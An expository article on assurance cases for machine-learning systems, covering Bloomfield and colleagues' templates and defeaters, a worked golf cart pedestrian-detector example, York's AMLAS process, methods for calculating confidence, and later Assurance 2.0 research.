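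The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. It depends on showing that the requirements cover everything needed for safety, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. Separate templates cover the requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes.

The hazard template, for example, requires the developer to justify the risk criteria, the method and the competence of the people involved, and to show that they found the relevant scenarios and possible controls. These requirements are not new, but machine learning makes it harder to decide, for instance, which of a network's wrong answers count as dangerous failures.

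Because the claims are so general, most of the practical help is in the accompanying text, which explains the reasoning, suggests evidence and lists defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues call this scaffolding. Among other things, they wanted a good template to guide users without stopping them from thinking beyond it, and to help explain risks to people without technical training.

Bloomfield and colleagues left the division of work between people and AI for later, although mechanics and other staff still work around a vehicle with nobody on board. Their templates also do not fully cover the platforms that run machine-learning software.

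### The claim that requirements are well-defined

The requirements template deals with a step in almost every safety case, where a developer argues that the system is safe by showing that it meets a set of requirements. This works only if the requirements capture safety properly, so Bloomfield and colleagues make that condition a side claim and divide it into three parts.

- The requirements are well-defined, meaning that they are clear, feasible and possible to verify.
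- They are complete, so they cover every applicable safety issue.
- They are valid, so a system that meets them has an acceptable level of risk.

The requirement "the cart shall detect pedestrians" is not well-defined because it doesn't specify how far away the pedestrians are or how often the cart may miss one. A better version, with invented figures, is "in daylight on the site's own roads, the cart shall detect 99% of pedestrians up to 20 metres ahead". To support the claim that the new version is well-defined, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a review by people who know the system, its intended use and how to test machine learning.

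For the neural network, they treat the training data as the source of most of the detailed requirements. Well-defined data has correct and consistent labels. For example, the box drawn around a person should not cut off the legs in some pictures and leave a wide margin in others. The data should also represent the place of use, including its weather and backgrounds. But it does not need to match how often things occur there, and the developer may include extra examples of rare, dangerous events.

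In their worked diagram, Bloomfield and colleagues attach three defeaters to the claim. The table applies them to the cart.

| Reason for doubt | How it arises on the cart | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear how a requirement traces to the network | Engineers can link "detect wheelchair users" to pictures and tests, but not to particular settings in the network | Test more cases, and state more clearly what the network can and cannot detect |
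| It is hard to divide requirements among components | Nobody knows in advance how much the network can do and how much the LiDAR must do | Add a safety monitor, or set a more realistic requirement |
| It is hard to derive test cases | "Person" might include a passenger in a parked car or a face on a poster | Use the difficulty of writing tests to find and correct vague wording |

At first, the doubts appear in the diagram as red ovals that defeat the claim. A side claim justifies the choice of doubts, in this example on the grounds that a qualified review identified them. As the developer collects evidence, the ovals become ordinary claims that support the case.

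Answering a doubt can change the system's requirements as well as the diagram. Suppose the developer responds to the traceability problem with several hundred extra tests on wheelchair users. The cart detects 99% of them at up to 10 metres but only 80% at 20 metres. More tests will not make the cart meet the original requirement, so the developer reduces the required detection distance for wheelchair users to 10 metres.

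The cart must then be able to stop within 10 metres. The illustrative brakes from earlier take 0.3 seconds to engage. Including that delay, the cart needs 5.5 metres to stop from 20 km/h but about 11.2 metres from 30 km/h (2.5 metres before the brakes engage and 8.7 metres of braking). These distances exclude the time it takes to detect someone. So a doubt about tracing requirements has led to a speed limit, which needs its own evidence and which the operator has to know about.

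Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a response to a doubt may only reduce its effect, or change what the assurance case claims. They want developers to explain such changes clearly to whoever accepts the risk and to the system's users.

A developer could answer almost any doubt by weakening the requirement until the system meets it. The requirement would be well-defined, but the system might not be safe. The validity claim should prevent this, because the weaker requirement still has to keep the risk acceptable. An assessor therefore has to check the validity claim again whenever a requirement changes. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly advise considering each defeater in every part of the case it could affect.

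They also report that every doubt about requirements raised in their workshops already had a place in the overall case, and take this as some assurance that the structure is right. This assurance is fairly weak, because a claim such as "the requirements are complete" is broad enough to cover almost any objection.

### The sensor template and its evidence

The sensor in the template is a camera with an object-classifying network trained on labelled pictures. Bloomfield and colleagues first separate conventional matters, such as whether the hardware can withstand heat and damp. The rest of the argument rests on how the developer built the network and how it performed in trials.

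In the development part, the developer argues that the algorithm suits the task, that the platform and tools are trustworthy, that the data is adequate and that the training process was sound. Adequate data means, for example, enough varied pictures with checked labels. Defeaters include poisoned data and irrelevant features that dominate the result. If every pedestrian in the training pictures stands on a pavement, the network may learn to detect pavements instead of pedestrians. Too much training can also make a network better on its training pictures but worse on new ones.

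Good development gives engineers some initial confidence, which trial results then raise or lower. A side claim has to justify how the engineers combine that initial confidence with the results. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim "extremely important and technically challenging".

They also compiled examples of evidence and the claims it might support, though they describe the claims as rather speculative. Comparing the evidence with the claims shows how far typical measurements were from what a safety case needs.

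| Evidence | Possible claim | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, a version of YOLO, handles at least 20 pictures a second on a general collection of photographs, with adequate accuracy | The software is fast enough | The photographs are unlikely to represent the vehicle's surroundings |
| After training on traffic lights, YOLOv3 has a recall of at least 0.87 | It finds 87% of traffic lights | The test pictures must represent the place of use |
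| A tracker followed 41% of pedestrians and lost 19% over 20 successive pictures | It identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second | A second may be too long, depending on speed |
| Two cameras with different algorithms each have a recall of 0.85 | Both miss the same vehicle 2% of the time | Their failures must be independent |
| Test drivers recorded 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles | There are at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence | Conventional vehicles in the United States have about 2 |

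The pedestrian claim is particularly generous. The 80% apparently includes the 40% of pedestrians whom the tracker neither followed properly nor lost. At 20 km/h the golf cart also travels 5.6 metres in a second and needs another 5.5 metres to stop. The crash figure is an upper limit and not an estimate, but it does not rule out a vehicle more than 40 times worse than an ordinary one.

Bloomfield and colleagues list the difficulty of comparing and combining such measurements as a defeater, and offer only further research as a response. Another is that the measurements may not reflect safety. An average accuracy score can give the same weight to a distant parked car and a child in front of the vehicle. They suggest linking each measurement to the hazard analysis, which would at least show the developer which errors matter most.

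### York's method for producing evidence

The University of York published another answer in February 2021, the same month as the final templates. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a process for producing the evidence while the developer builds the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues wrote it in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which had also partly funded TIGARS.

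AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation with the evidence from that stage. The process is iterative, so if verification shows that a detector performs badly at dusk, the team may have to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement.

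Hawkins and colleagues show how a requirement becomes more precise when it is translated from the vehicle to the model. At the vehicle level, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the vehicle is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

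A tester can measure this on any picture that someone has labelled with the correct box, without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But a model that misses a pedestrian draws no box, so it does not break the rule. The developer needs a separate requirement for missed pedestrians and must also show that the labelled pictures represent the crossings where the vehicle will drive.

AMLAS gives developers more detailed instructions than the templates do, with required activities and documents at every stage, but its scope is narrower. It concentrates on models trained on labelled data before they enter service, and it takes the safety requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable risk, as an input. The argument for the component assumes that engineers have allocated those requirements correctly, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption.

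The two approaches could work well together. A developer might use AMLAS to organise the work on a pedestrian detector and defeaters to question the resulting argument. Someone would still have to decide how good the detector needs to be and whether the test results apply to real roads.

### Bias, numbers and effectiveness

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2011 article by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which criticised the use of safety cases in certification, for the view that confirmation bias is an endemic weakness. A team that has to show the golf cart is safe will naturally collect successful stops. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but point out that reviewers are usually involved only occasionally and mostly near the end. Defeaters, counter-cases and the test for weak evidence are meant to counter the bias throughout the work.

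This is a good reply as long as people look for doubts honestly, but the team writing a case can also choose doubts it already knows how to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and of superficial arguments. It proposes recording why each doubt is in the case, what the doubt assumes and how serious it is. The record matters most when the team dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can then check the reasoning.

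Counting answered doubts is a poor substitute. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an existing method that reports how many defeaters, or doubts, have been resolved out of the total, but nobody has defined how much confidence each one should add. A team that has answered 8 doubts out of 10 could add 90 trivial ones, answer them all and report 98 out of 100, even though the two serious doubts are still open.

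More elaborate calculations have problems too. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases. By changing the proposers' own examples, they showed that every method could produce implausible results, as Bloomfield and Rushby report.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond by judging whether the argument is sound before calculating confidence in it. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each bottom claim. For 20 claims at 99%, that gives about 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each claim. For the same 20 claims, the total doubt is at most 20%, so confidence is at least 80%.

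These calculations are easier to check than the ones Graydon and Holloway examined, but their inputs are still judgements. "99%" could come from thousands of trials or from a guess. The claims may not be independent if one test team produced the evidence for all of them. Large cases are also a problem. With 200 claims at 99%, the product falls to 13%, and the total doubt is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby's suggestion to use rough numbers for "what if" experiments is more convincing, because a team can run them early to find which weak claim matters most.

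Good evidence that assurance cases make systems safer is also hard to find. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the cases "have served traditional safety-critical systems well", and cite a 2015 report for NASA on current practice. But measuring the effect would require comparing similar systems with and without such cases. That comparison is difficult because serious accidents are rare, and companies that write good cases may also be more careful in other ways. Bloomfield and Rushby planned to evaluate their method using Graydon's ideas for stating what a safety case is supposed to achieve.

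Bloomfield and colleagues' early evidence was limited to "some success" in training and research projects. They report that the templates were well received, but they had not yet applied them to a specific autonomous vehicle. The worked examples show that experts can use the method to find gaps, but not that it prevents accidents or finds more gaps than an equally careful review would.

Adelard sells CAE training and software. By January 2020 it had trained 50 engineers in Assurance 2.0, had 200 more on a waiting list, and was extending ASCE to support the method. The waiting list shows demand for the training, but not that the method works.

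### Development since 2021

Much of the later work took place in Clarissa, a project in the ARCOS programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* lists the partners as Honeywell Aerospace, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other regulators gave the project their perspective. The partners produced software tools, also called Clarissa, which build on ASCE and are available from Adelard, according to SRI International.

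Some of this work automates checks on an argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies a logical reasoning program to the meaning of cases written in ASCE. Such a program can check only what is written in the case. If a case includes the claim that the simulator represents the road, someone still has to compare the two.

The templates had left open how best to record defeaters, including defeaters of other defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby returned to the subject in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), as part of the Clarissa project. Other researchers have tried to make defeaters easier to find. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines in two case studies whether language models can identify them, partly because Bloomfield and Rushby's standard calls for a thorough search. A model can suggest many defeaters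 quickly, but engineers then have to work out which ones matter.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also revised their views on confidence. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) argued that no single measurement can express confidence, and proposed looking at the positive argument, the doubts raised against it and the doubts that remain. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) described four perspectives, with probability separate from logical soundness.

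The latest method, in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026), returns to probability. It now calculates confidence differently depending on how independent or diverse the sub-claims are and how they remove concerns about the claim above them. This change is sensible because two different tests of the same detector can make up for each other's weaknesses, whereas a claim about the brakes and a claim about the camera both have to be true. The method uses only elementary probability, so reviewers should find it fairly easy to follow, though they still have to agree on the initial figures.

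A more philosophical paper, *Understanding* (2026), compares Assurance 2.0 with Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge. Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a statement that is not strictly true but helps people understand something. The formula for the cart's stopping distance is an example, because it assumes constant deceleration, which real brakes only approximate. The paper recommends representing such simplifications more explicitly in assurance cases. It also finds that Assurance 2.0 needs better ways for people to show that they understand an argument.

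*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers Assurance 2.0 for the most capable general-purpose AI models. It concludes that Assurance 2.0's probability calculation is a reasonable choice when developers have already established that an argument is sound and need only a rough estimate of confidence. Clarissa can do the calculation by adding up doubts, and colours each part of the case according to the result. The paper describes this method as relatively pessimistic, so the method suits small arguments in which confidence is already high. A safety case for a general-purpose model may be neither small nor well supported, since people can use the model for tasks its developers never tested.
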